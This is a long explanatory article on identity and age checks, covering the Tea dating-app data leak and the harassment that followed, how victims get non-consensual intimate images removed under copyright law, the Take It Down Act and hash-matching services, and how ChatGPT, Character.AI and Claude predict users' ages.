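Tea gave two explanations. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, the company said it had not moved some old material into its newer, more secure system. On Instagram, it said it had kept the old images to meet law-enforcement standards on cyberbullying, according to *The safe place for women to talk wasn't so safe* (Dissent, 2025). The first explanation describes an oversight. If Tea instead kept the pictures on purpose, as the second implies, it should have said so in its privacy policy.

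The leak contained no selfies from after February 2024. Tea may have deleted the newer ones as promised or kept them somewhere the intruders did not reach, and users had no way to tell which.

### Three exposures in a month

404 Media's *Women Dating Safety App 'Tea' Breached, Users' IDs Posted to 4chan* reported on 25 July 2025 that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had found Tea's images in online storage that anyone could open without a password. They posted the images on the board. Tea counted about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 from its identity checks and about 59,000 from posts, comments and private messages.

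Three days later 404 Media reported a second flaw, which exposed private messages. While preparing its longer investigation in August, it found a third, which exposed the people Tea paid to promote the app.

| What was exposed | Period it covered | How an outsider could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| About 72,000 images, including 13,000 from identity checks | Before 24 February 2024 | Open the storage address; it required no login |
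| More than 1.1 million private messages | Early 2023 to July 2025 | Use the access key that every Tea account came with |
| Promoters' names, phone numbers, emails and payments | Until August 2025 | Add "/admin" to a public web address |

Fewer women had documents leaked than the headlines suggested. Tea's *Notice of a Data Breach*, a letter to affected users, states that the image each recipient had provided included some combination of her name, birth date and a licence, passport or other government number. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 4,244 people affected and dates the letters 28 August, five weeks after the theft. If each of these women sent one document, about a third of the 13,000 verification images showed one. The count probably excludes women who had sent only a selfie, although strangers could use their faces to humiliate them just as easily.

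The messages were more dangerous than the pictures. Women had written about abortions, unfaithful partners and abuse, often giving their own phone numbers, real names or social media accounts. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users’ DMs About Abortions and Cheating* describes how easily its reporters identified some users who had chosen anonymous screen names. The messages also contained serious accusations against men, some of whom readers could identify. Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, worried about women in Texas, where private citizens can sue anyone who helps with an unlawful abortion.

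Kasra Rahjerdi, the researcher who found the second flaw, saw signs that someone else had accessed the system, but nobody has shown that the messages spread as the pictures did. Tea announced that intruders had accessed "some" direct messages, which Fortune's *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women, shuts down* (2025) reported the next morning. 404 Media objected that Tea presented this as part of the first breach and left out that more than a million messages had been exposed. Tea switched off private messaging.

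The identity check caused only the leak of verification images. The messages would have been exposed even if Tea had never asked for a selfie, but the check helped persuade women that they could speak freely. One user, who had posted about a man who abused her when she was a minor, told 404 Media that she felt safe sharing intimate details because Tea advertised itself as a safe, anonymous space for women.

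### What happened to the women

Hostile men wanted to harm the app before anyone found the open storage. According to InsideHook, a 4chan thread was calling for a "hack and leak" campaign the evening before the pictures appeared. Unlike a thief who steals licences from a car-rental desk, usually to sell them, the people who copied Tea's files wanted to punish the women for joining, so a selfie with no name attached was useful to them.

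Someone built a website that showed visitors the verification selfies in pairs and asked them to choose the more attractive woman. It published lists of the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked women. The BBC's *My ex stalked me, so I joined a 'dating safety' app* found other sites and apps that encouraged harassment, and posts on X and TikTok that mocked the women's looks. A lawyer for one woman said she suffered immense online abuse and became "the subject of ridicule". Researchers at the Centre for Countering Digital Hate counted more than 12,000 posts mentioning Tea on 4chan between 23 July and 12 August, though some were from before the leak and not all of them were necessarily abusive.

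Two maps on Google Maps supposedly showed where Tea's users were. One woman had joined Tea after an ex-boyfriend stalked her and forced her to move. She found her exact address on a map, without her name, and feared that he could now find her. She told the BBC that she was moving in with loved ones to feel safe. Google deleted the maps after the BBC reported them.

Photographs taken on phones often contain location data, and Willison noted that many of Tea's did. The maps showed 33,000 pins, more than the 13,000 verification images, so unless the mapmakers invented many of them, some of the locations must have come from pictures in posts and messages. The New York Times could not verify that the locations were accurate or belonged to particular users, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tea app fallout worsens as leaked selfies used in rating site*. Tea could have removed the location data from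 every picture on upload without making its check less effective.

Tea offered two years of identity monitoring to the women who received its letter, but this does not protect a woman whose stalker has learned where she lives.

### Whether a selfie kept men out

A selfie may convince a reviewer or a program that the face is a woman's, but it does not show that the face belongs to the sender, so a man can submit a picture of his sister or of a stranger. Men have gotten into the app. 404 Media's *Company Helps Men Scrub Negative Posts About Them from Tea App* quotes the founder of a paid removal service, who said in 2026 that he and all his representatives were men with Tea accounts. He was advertising his access, so he had reason to exaggerate it, but 404 Media also reports that men regularly infiltrate such groups.

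Even a perfect check of users' sex would have left gaps. A woman can show a post to the man it describes, and some of the removal service's clients are women who want posts about their husbands or boyfriends taken down. The selfie check probably stopped men who were merely curious, much as an age check seems to stop casual visitors to pornographic sites, though how many it stopped is unknown. It did not stop the men on 4chan, who took the images without needing an account.

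The check could also wrongly reject women. A lawsuit in Illinois alleges that Tea analysed the geometry of users' faces to verify their identity and gender, according to *Tea Lawsuit Claims Dating App Illegally Collects, Distributes Illinois Residents’ Biometric Data*. If so, the software would be most likely to reject women whose faces it rated as less typically female, including some transgender women. Women who cover their faces would have trouble with any check that requires a selfie. The number of false rejections is unknown. The queue also delayed access. Vollert's interviewee waited more than a week, which would be too long for a woman who wanted to look up a man she was meeting within days.

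Few women seem to have been put off. Days after the breach became news, Tea said it had received more than 2.5 million requests to join. Women who wanted warnings about a particular man had a stronger reason to complete the check than the adults in the film-clip experiment, half of whom gave up at a face scan. That figure leaves out women who stayed away because they were hiding from someone and did not want to send a company their face, and they may have needed the warnings most.

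Tea could have run the selfie check on the user's phone, as Discord now does for age estimates, and kept only the result. Hash matching recognises copies of a known picture without storing the picture, but it would not have helped because Tea had to judge a new face each time.

### The men named in the posts

Checking that a user was a woman did not show that her posts were true. Some men said that women with a grudge had misrepresented them or published their personal details, and Michigan Public (2025) described the accusations on Tea as anonymous and one-sided. The woman whose address appeared on the map had also found some of the app's information unreliable. The check made such errors harder to correct because men could not join to read what women had written about them.

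Men who heard about a post could complain, and Cook said in May 2025 that Tea received three legal threats a day. Tori Benitez, who handled complaints for the company that spring, told 404 Media that when a complaint seemed legally threatening, she sometimes asked the woman who wrote the post whether it was true and whether she had evidence. Some women sent court documents. If the woman didn't answer in time, Tea deleted the post. Benitez did not always understand why some posts stayed up and others were removed, and she said that Cook took over one complaint because he knew the man personally. A frightened woman might well not have answered, so the procedure could remove true warnings as well as false ones.

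Outside businesses now sell men services that the app denies them. The removal service claims to have taken down more than 2,500 posts for 759 clients. Teachecker (2026), a lookup service, asks a man for details such as his first name, age, location and a photograph from a dating profile, then tells him whether he seems to appear on Tea. Men who have never used the app therefore send identifying details to an outside business to find out whether they appear on it.

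### Lawsuits, app stores and the new check

More than ten women filed class actions against Tea within weeks. The plaintiffs include a single mother fleeing domestic violence and a woman who had used the app to warn others about an alleged rapist, according to the Daily Herald. A federal magistrate in San Francisco combined five of the suits into one. Some plaintiffs had also sued X, arguing that it made the breach worse, but they dropped that claim in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Tea Dating Advice Data Breach Victims Drop Claim Against X Corp*, 2025). Three users brought the separate Illinois case over facial data (Wood, *Tea Dating App Hit With BIPA Suit Over Photo Verifications*, 2025).

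After the first suits, Tea changed its terms of service to make users waive the right to join a class action. In early 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the combined case, arguing that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury (Mealey's' *Women’s Dating Advice App Seeks To Dismiss ‘Hyperbolic’ Data Hack Complaint* (2026)). That argument is more plausible for women whose leaked licence numbers have not yet been misused than for women whose faces appeared on a ranking site. Truth in Advertising, an American consumer group, lists the case as pending.

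Apple removed Tea from its App Store in October 2025, citing failures in content moderation and user privacy and an excessive number of complaints, some about minors' personal information. Google kept the Android version. Tea has since relaunched through a website and an updated Android app. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found hundreds of TikTok videos promoting Tea without disclosing that they were paid advertisements.

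The relaunched service uses an outside verification company. New users must submit either a selfie video or a photograph with a government ID, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. Passing off someone else's video as your own is harder than doing so with a photograph, so the new check should keep out more men. The second option again collects government IDs, which Tea had stopped requiring in 2023. Using a vendor may keep the images out of Tea's storage, but the women are safer only if the vendor deletes the images and doesn't send copies back.

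Within weeks of Tea's leak, TeaOnHer, an imitator on which men comment on women, also leaked its users' driving licences and selfies. The flaw apparently stayed open for a week after the technology site TechCrunch found it. At that point the company had made no public comment and given no sign that it had told users about the leak (The Independent's *A male revenge app is currently #2 on the app charts*). Apple removed TeaOnHer along with Tea. The BBC found that men on such copycat apps had also posted intimate images of women without their consent.

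## Getting intimate images taken down

The women whose selfies leaked from Tea could have decided not to join, but a woman who finds a sexual picture of herself on a website has little choice but to deal with the company that hosts it. She has to tell the company where the picture is, that she is the person in it and that she did not agree to its publication. Some companies also want her name, her home address, an identity document or another copy of the picture.

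Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, shared without that person's consent. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of investigations into such cases, cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% of all respondents and 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced image-based sexual abuse, a wider category that includes threats to share images. The person responsible is most often a current or former partner, so victims have reason to ask who will read what they write on a removal form.

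### Copyright notices

Legal experts have long advised victims to use copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American statute, requires platforms to remove copyrighted work promptly after a valid notice. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so victims can use this route for selfies but not for pictures that an ex-partner took. It is also poorly suited to AI-generated fakes.

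*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists what X, formerly Twitter, required in a takedown notice: a full name, an email address, a street address, a job title and employer, a signature and a legal declaration. The form also required a link to the original work, so a victim had to have another copy of the picture online. X then sent the whole complaint, including the victim's name and addresses, to the person who had posted the picture. If that person was a former partner she had moved to get away from, the notice would give him her new address. She could pay a service to file for her, but many victims cannot afford one.

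X's separate form for non-consensual nudity required an official ID, which the copyright form did not, but it did not require a street address or a link to the original.

### What X removed in the 2024 audit

Qiwei and colleagues tested both forms. They generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used face-search tools to confirm that the faces matched no real person. They posted each picture on X ten times from ten new accounts, then reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity. Every report said the woman had not consented to the post and asked X to remove it immediately. The nudity reports contained little more than that, but the copyright reports added a long legal statement, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a brief one in a preliminary test.

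X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the other 25 during the three weeks the researchers watched. X temporarily suspended the five accounts the researchers had reported for copyright infringement and emailed each of them the full complaint, but it sent nothing to the other five accounts.

The difference is far too large to be chance, even though X handled the copies of each picture in batches, so the 25 results are not fully independent. The cause is less certain. The lead researcher told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Legal pressure is the most likely explanation, since only the copyright reports were backed by a law. But those reports also contained a longer, more formal message, and the two forms asked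 for different details. The paper does not explain how five invented women met the demand for an official ID. If X silently discarded reports without a valid document, the identity check may account for some of the failures. The pictures also drew only about eight views each, and a widely shared picture might have received more attention.

The audit also suggests that demanding personal details may do little to prevent false claims. The researchers filled in the copyright form with made-up names and randomly chosen American addresses, and X removed 25 pictures, apparently without checking the details. An honest victim has to declare under penalty of perjury that her notice is accurate, so she gives her real address, but a liar can enter any address.

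The 2024 audit's figure of zero dates from before X had a legal duty to remove such pictures, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment since. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a November study of sexualised images that people made with X's chatbot, still cites the audit as its evidence on X's removals.

### What the platforms' own forms ask for

For *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on seven large services step by step, as a victim would, between February and May 2026. Most of the services expect people to have an account to report a post inside the app. To open one, a victim would have to accept the terms of service and give personal data to the company that is hosting her picture. All seven offer some way to report without an account, though several discourage it.

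| Service | Reporting without an account | What else the reporter meets |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Separate form | Meta, which owns both, accepts a report from the person depicted, or from someone with the same name, as a sign that consent was missing |
| TikTok | Separate form | One form covers both adult images and child abuse |
| Reddit | Possible, but Reddit prefers reports from logged-in users | Reddit does not accept screenshots as evidence |
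| Snapchat | Possible, with a warning that leaving out a username may limit the investigation | Snapchat asks for a detailed description, and for a second report inside the app |
| Google Search | Possible, with a prompt to sign in for faster help | The picture must be intimate, published without consent, and not one she is currently paid for |
| X | Possible | A Take It Down Act option, with a request for more details about what is happening |

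Meta's rule about names is a light check. It requires one fact connecting the reporter to the picture, and only when the post or its caption gives a name. An impostor could pass it by typing that name into the form.

The services also differ in what happens while a victim waits. TikTok and X hide the reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. None of the seven gave a clear date for a decision. Platforms also use different names for this kind of image. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2025 review of eight platforms by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, which counted 31 terms.

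### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, lets American victims get intimate images removed without relying on copyright. Its criminal ban on publishing these images without consent, including realistic AI fakes, took effect immediately. Platforms have had to provide a removal process since 19 May 2026.

The duty falls on services that mainly host what their users post, and on sites that regularly publish NCII. It covers nonprofit organisations but not broadband or email providers, according to the law-firm alert *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. A victim or her authorised representative can make the request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one site's version of the form, lists the four things a valid request must contain:

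1. a physical or electronic signature
2. enough information to find the picture, such as its web address
3. a brief statement, in good faith, that someone published it without consent
4. contact information

Once a platform has a valid request, it must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. In the Michigan researchers' preliminary tests, X had removed the post they reported but left up a duplicate from the same account.

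The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, tells platforms to make requests easy, accept them from people without accounts, and give each one a tracking number. A platform that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The guidance doesn't cover whether or how a platform should check that the person asking is the person in the picture.

In practice, the Take It Down Act discourages identity checks. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* points out that a single complaint is enough to show a breach if it proves that someone sent a valid request and the image is still online. A platform that insisted on a passport would be refusing a request that already contained everything the law requires. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC's Take It Down Act Stakeholder Letter Signals a New Compliance Priority* (2026) adds that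 the 48-hour removal deadline leaves little time to verify anything.

| Route | What the victim provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice on X (2024) | Name, email, street address, job, link to the original, legal declaration | X and the person who posted the picture |
| X's nudity form (2024) | Name, email, official ID, link to the post | X |
| Take It Down Act request | Signature, location of the picture, statement, contact details | The platform |
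| Hash-matching service | A short code computed from the picture | The service and the platforms that take part |

The Act requires much less information than the copyright route, but it sets no limit on how long a platform may keep a request. Each request links a signature and contact details to the location of an intimate image.

### Enforcement since May 2026

On 20 May the FTC announced warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. One version, the *TIDA Nudify Warning Letter Template*, was apparently meant for services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The agency also opened a complaint site. In September it told victims in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to use the site if a platform had not removed the picture or answered within 48 hours.

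Prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions. The Justice Department reported one conviction in the first year, of an Ohio man who made sexual deepfakes to harass his victims. By June, federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York had announced two arrests, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

None of this shows how often platforms have met the deadline or how often people have abused the removal process. The Act does not require platforms to include these images in their transparency reports, so there is no public count of requests, refusals or mistaken removals.

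### Why victims do not report

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults between April and August 2025 about reporting intimate images of themselves. The interviews averaged 106 minutes, and a trauma-informed consultant sat in on them.

Several participants were afraid of the reporting process. One had nude photos stolen in a Snapchat breach and no longer had copies, so they had to find the pictures on the abusive site, take screenshots and send those to Google. They asked how they could know "that Google is not gonna get hacked." They repeated the process five more times as reports failed or the pictures came back, deleting the screenshots each time. A man whose pictures had circulated in a Discord group was extremely careful when using Instagram's menus, because a wrong tap might notify the person who was threatening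 him.

Others learned to expect punishment for reporting. One participant reported a man on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images while she was a minor, and moderators banned her for "unsafe activity". When she later reported a threat on Reddit, she left out parts of what had happened because she feared another ban. Some participants reported less, or stopped reporting, because they thought the perpetrator might file a complaint against them.

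Platforms also discourage people by not replying. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, Britain's largest domestic-abuse charity, in which more than half of those who had reported intimate image abuse got no reply from the platform, and 41% of all who reported had done so more than three times to try to get one. The forms are hard even for people with nothing at stake. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers acting out a report felt something like writer's block when they had to describe the abuse.

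This evidence is more useful for understanding why reporting is painful than for estimating how many victims give up. Thirteen interviews are too few to give a rate, and the researchers chose only people who had at least begun a report. None of the studies tested an identity check on its own. The closest evidence is the American film-clip experiment, in which 77% of adults abandoned a plain ID check. Victims have much stronger reasons to continue, but they are also asked to attach their legal name to a nude picture.

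### Whether to check who is asking

EFF asked Congress to add protections for lawful speech to the bill, but Congress passed it without them. The group says it will watch for takedowns that censor lawful material. Platforms have two days to decide on a request and an incentive to delete, because a platform that ignores a valid request risks a fine, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over the removal. The copyright notices in the Michigan audit carried a declaration under penalty of perjury, but the four elements of a request under the new Act include nothing comparable. Someone who wants to hide a news photograph, or a film that an adult performer sells, needs only a signature and a false statement.

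The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims of image abuse, shares free-speech groups' worry. Harlan and colleagues report that it called the Act "highly susceptible to abuse" because the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. The group has no interest in making removal harder for victims, so its criticism carries particular weight. When the Act became law, *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed* (Bellan, 2025) reported the same concern about lax standards for verifying claims.

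One problem with identity checks is that a passport confirms its holder's name but does not show that the holder is the person in the picture unless somebody compares the two faces, and many intimate pictures show no face. To make the check work, a company would have to compare a victim's passport photograph with her nude picture and keep a file on the comparison, at least until it had decided on her request. That file would be more damaging in a breach than the ID photographs Discord lost. The check also takes time, and most of the harm comes early. One of the women interviewed said that Tumblr took two weeks to remove her picture, and by then people had shared and downloaded it too often for the removal to matter.

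Whether a platform should demand identity documents before removing a picture depends on how many requests are false and how much harm each kind of error does. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are false. Demanding identity documents stops 40 of the false requests but causes 40% of the victims, or 380 people, to give up. The check prevents 40 wrongful removals and leaves 380 abusive pictures online, so it is justified only if a wrongful removal does more than 9.5 times as much harm as an abusive picture that stays up. If half of the 1,000 requests were false, the check would, at the same rates, prevent 400 wrongful removals and leave 200 abusive pictures online, and it would be justified if a wrongful removal did more than half as much harm.

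So the answer depends heavily on how many requests are false, a figure platforms do not have to publish. It also depends on the service, since false requests are probably rarer on a site that exists to host stolen nudes than on one where adult performers have rivals and obsessive former customers who might file them.

Harlan and colleagues propose removing the picture first, on the reporter's word, and checking afterwards. Whoever posted it could appeal, and the platform could restore it. The platform would then check only disputed cases instead of every victim. One participant in the Michigan interviews wanted a similar process, based on a signed statement that she was in the work and had not agreed to its publication. The other side would have a chance to answer because, she said, "I don't want this process to be abusable."

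Supporters of removing images before reviewing them tend to understate the harm. Taking down a news photograph for two days in the last week of an election can destroy its news value, and a harasser could report a performer's films again after each successful appeal. Platforms could reduce the second problem by refusing repeated requests to remove material they have already reviewed. But the Act does not require platforms to offer appeals, so a performer whose film is removed can appeal only if the platform chooses to allow it. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that platforms should protect both victims' privacy and lawful sexual content, which would mean doing more than the law requires.

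### From sending the picture to sending a code

Removing a post does little if someone uploads the picture again. Platforms can block repeat uploads by hash matching, which compares short codes computed from images. Someone first has to compute the code for the picture that is to be blocked.

In Facebook's first attempt, a pilot in Australia in November 2017, the victim had to let Facebook see the picture she wanted to keep strangers from seeing. She filled in a form on the website of the regulator eSafety and then sent the image to herself on Facebook's Messenger. The regulator told Facebook about the request without seeing the picture. A trained Facebook employee looked at it, confirmed that it was intimate and computed the hash. Facebook wanted a person to check so that nobody could use the system to block ordinary pictures. It then asked her to delete the message and deleted its own copy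 once she had.

StopNCII, which a British charity has run since 2021, moved the computation to the victim's own phone or computer:

1. She confirms that she is an adult and is in the picture, then selects it on her device.
2. Software in her browser computes the hash. The picture never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII stores the hash, gives her a case number and sends the hash to the platforms that take part.
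4. Each platform computes hashes of its users' posts and compares them with the list.
5. If two hashes match, the platform checks the post against its own rules and can remove it.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. The service began before the Act of the same name and is separate from it. The FTC recommends that platforms send the hashes of pictures they remove to these two services, so that a report to one company can protect the victim on others.

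Nobody in this process needs to know the victim's name, and a platform's staff see the picture only if someone has already posted it there. The code carries some risk, since researchers have reconstructed rough versions of pictures from hashes of this kind, but a stolen list of codes is far less dangerous than the photographs themselves would be. The scheme still relies on the reporter's word that she is in the picture. If a stranger submitted a still from a performer's film, a reviewer checking the match would see a sexual image and might well remove it.

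### Why a near-copy still matches

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it cannot match a picture to a copy saved at lower quality. For photographs, StopNCII uses a perceptual hash called PDQ, which Facebook made public in 2019. PDQ shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark across it, recording 1 for each value above the median and 0 for the rest. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of their 256 digits. Facebook suggested treating two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer.

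A much simplified version uses the brightness of eight patches of a picture, with invented values.

| Version | Brightness of the eight patches | Median | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 90, 60, 150, 40, 210, 70 | 120 | 11001010 |
| Darker copy, saved at lower quality | 180, 160, 83, 52, 137, 35, 188, 64 | 110 | 11001010 |
| Mirror image | 70, 210, 40, 150, 60, 90, 180, 200 | 120 | 01010011 |

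Every value in the second row has changed, but the same patches are still brighter than the median, so the code is the same. Mirroring the picture moves the patches, and four of the eight digits differ, as they would for an unrelated picture. A platform can test mirrored and rotated versions too. Heavy cropping, a large caption or a new background is harder to anticipate, and Qiwei and colleagues warn in the audit that people can easily edit a picture enough to get past the filter.

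The Act requires less than this technology can do. Its duty covers "known identical copies", so a platform that removed exact duplicates and ignored a cropped one could argue that it had complied.

### What hash matching cannot reach

A hash can only be used to find versions of a picture that already exists. An AI tool can produce a new fake of the same woman in seconds, with a different pose and so a different hash, and she would have to report each new fake separately. Harlan and colleagues note that perpetrators who learn of a removal can quickly generate and post new variants. They cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that X's chatbot, Grok, produced about three million sexualised images within days of a change to its image editing in late 2025.

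Companies also cannot find intimate images in end-to-end encrypted messages, because they cannot see the pictures. Instagram recently dropped this encryption from its messages, which lets it look for more of this material. EFF fears that the Act will push other companies to do the same. That would harm some victims, since people escaping violent partners often rely on encrypted messages to arrange their safety.

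The scheme also depends on companies choosing to join. According to Harlan and colleagues, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X take part in StopNCII, but a site that exists to share stolen nudes has no reason to. The participant who kept sending screenshots to Google faced such sites. Google removed links to the pictures, the sites uploaded the pictures again, and the participant filled in the form every two or three days. StopNCII could not have stopped those sites. To use it on the platforms that take part, the participant would first have had to download their own pictures from one of the sites, because the software needs a copy to compute the code.

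## Age prediction in chatbots

A victim describes the abuse once on a removal form, but a chatbot may hold months of conversations about it. OpenAI uses the general topics of people's ChatGPT conversations, along with other account data, to guess whether they are under 18, and restricts the accounts of those who seem to be. An adult misjudged as a minor can lift the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, the vendor that Discord tested in Britain and then dropped. Users don't have to submit anything for this form of age inference, so only those it flags are asked for proof.

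### Why OpenAI started predicting ages

Panzer (2026) notes in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that seven lawsuits in 2025 alleged that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* reports that OpenAI also faced wrongful-death suits, one of them over a teenage boy's suicide, and an FTC investigation into how its chatbots affect children. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025 and appointed a council of eight mental health experts the following month.

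OpenAI also had a commercial reason to tell adults from minors, because it planned to launch an "adult mode" in early 2026 that would allow erotic text chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the company's advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January. In early March, OpenAI postponed it indefinitely, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

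OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and said the European Union would follow within weeks. On 18 August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with study tools and stricter limits, and started moving everyone it believed to be under 18 to that version. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the worldwide change would take about two weeks.

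### What the software looks at

In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds "general topics you talk about". The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and switches it on automatically* (2026) that OpenAI says it reads more than 2,000 signals and that this is minimally invasive. A prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up. When the software is unsure, OpenAI gives the user the restricted version.

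ChatGPT still works in a restricted account but handles some subjects more cautiously, including graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI shows no adverts in these accounts, so some adults wrongly classified as minors may be happy to keep them.

An adult who wants to leave the under-18 experience verifies their age through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both. Users may cover the ID number before they photograph the document. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age.

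After a successful age check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. People who dislike having their habits analysed can therefore stop the predictions by showing their face or passport to another company, if their account offers the check. They can also object by email.

OpenAI promised in January that users wrongly placed in the teenage version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. But according to its help page, only adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time. For others, the option depends on the account. A fault in the mobile app has also shown the verification button to people who could not use it. Predictions can change, so a person who has used the adult version for a year can still be moved to the teenage one.

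### The same mistake on Character.AI and Claude

When a chatbot company mistakes an adult for a minor, the effect on the adult depends on how the company restricts minors. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It combined its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. An adult misjudged as a minor loses open-ended chat, the service's main feature, but can still use some of the others.

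Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude. In December 2025 it said that its software flags users who say in a conversation that they are minors, and that it disables an account after a review confirms this. It was also developing software to detect subtler signs. Anthropic asks the owners of some flagged accounts for an identity document. An adult wrongly judged to be a minor would lose the account and everything in it. A rate of false flags that is tolerable for ChatGPT, where the adult loses access to some role play, could therefore be unacceptable for Claude.

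### Why many of the flagged users are adults

When most of a chatbot's users are adults, even accurate age-prediction software flags many adults as minors. The table uses invented numbers for a chatbot with 100 million users. It shows how the results change when the share of minors changes and when the company makes the software more cautious.

| Users who are minors | Minors the software catches | Adults it wrongly flags | People flagged | Adults among them |
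|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 9 million minors, 4.5 million adults | A third |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 1.8 million minors, 4.9 million adults | Nearly three quarters |
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 million minors, 9 million adults | Almost half |

The software in the first two rows is equally accurate. Adults make up a larger share of flagged users in the second row because there are fewer minors to find, while 5% of a slightly larger number of adults is still millions of people. In the third row, the company accepts more false flags to miss fewer minors, so it catches another 500,000 minors and restricts another 4.5 million adults. OpenAI moves ChatGPT in that direction by using the restricted version in doubtful cases, though by how much is unknown.

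Many of these adults would not take the selfie check. In the American experiment with film clips, about half the adults gave up at a face scan. If half the 4.5 million adults in the first row did the same, 2.25 million would stay in the teenage version. The share could be higher, because ChatGPT still answers most questions for people who skip the check.

ChatGPT's mix of users may be close to the first row. It had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, and the Journal reported in March that about 100 million were under 18. If those figures are right, wrongly flagging 1% of adults would affect about nine million people.

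### Adults flagged and teenagers missed

The Decoder reports that the software at times took about 12% of minors for adults, which would be about 12 million of the 100 million minors. That error rate is one reason the erotic mode worried OpenAI's staff. This is the best available accuracy figure, but it is second-hand, the system has probably changed since, and it doesn't measure how many adults the software takes for minors.

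Since the rollout, adults have complained about being mistaken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users stuck in teen mode who saw the check required to leave it as an invasion of their privacy. These complaints show that false flags happen but not how often, since adults whom the software judged correctly had no reason to complain.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in October 2026, tested whether the software finds teenagers who lie about their age. Testers opened accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers, mentioning locker combinations, puberty, summer camps and needing a lift from their parents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. When the testers wrote that they were 13, ChatGPT treated them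 as 13-year-olds in its replies, but it never moved the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

The software relies partly on an account's history, so a week on a few new accounts is a hard test. The testers also sent far more messages than most children would. But a child who lies at sign-up also starts with a new account, which is why Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioural signals better suited to a backup role. The test results are also compatible with the 12% figure, which may come mostly from older accounts. Torney and Radesky note in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in.

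Identifying teenage users helps only if the restricted version of the chatbot is safer. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after its teenage settings launched in August, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 201 prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis response. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the child to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the model in the same weeks, so the teenage settings may not have caused either change. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play before and after the launch.

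### What the conversations give away

Age prediction requires no new data from users, but it uses what they have already typed for a new purpose. People ask chatbots about subjects they might not raise with a doctor or a parent, and OpenAI now uses the subject of a question as evidence of the user's age. Discord, by contrast, says its age inference does not use messages.

OpenAI's help page does not explain whether its software sorts chats into broad subjects or examines individual sentences. The Common Sense test suggests broad subjects, because a system that searched every sentence for an age should have acted on "13". If so, the software intrudes on privacy less than many users would fear, but its accuracy is low partly for the same reason. To catch every child who mentioned their age, it would have to analyze everyone's conversations more closely.

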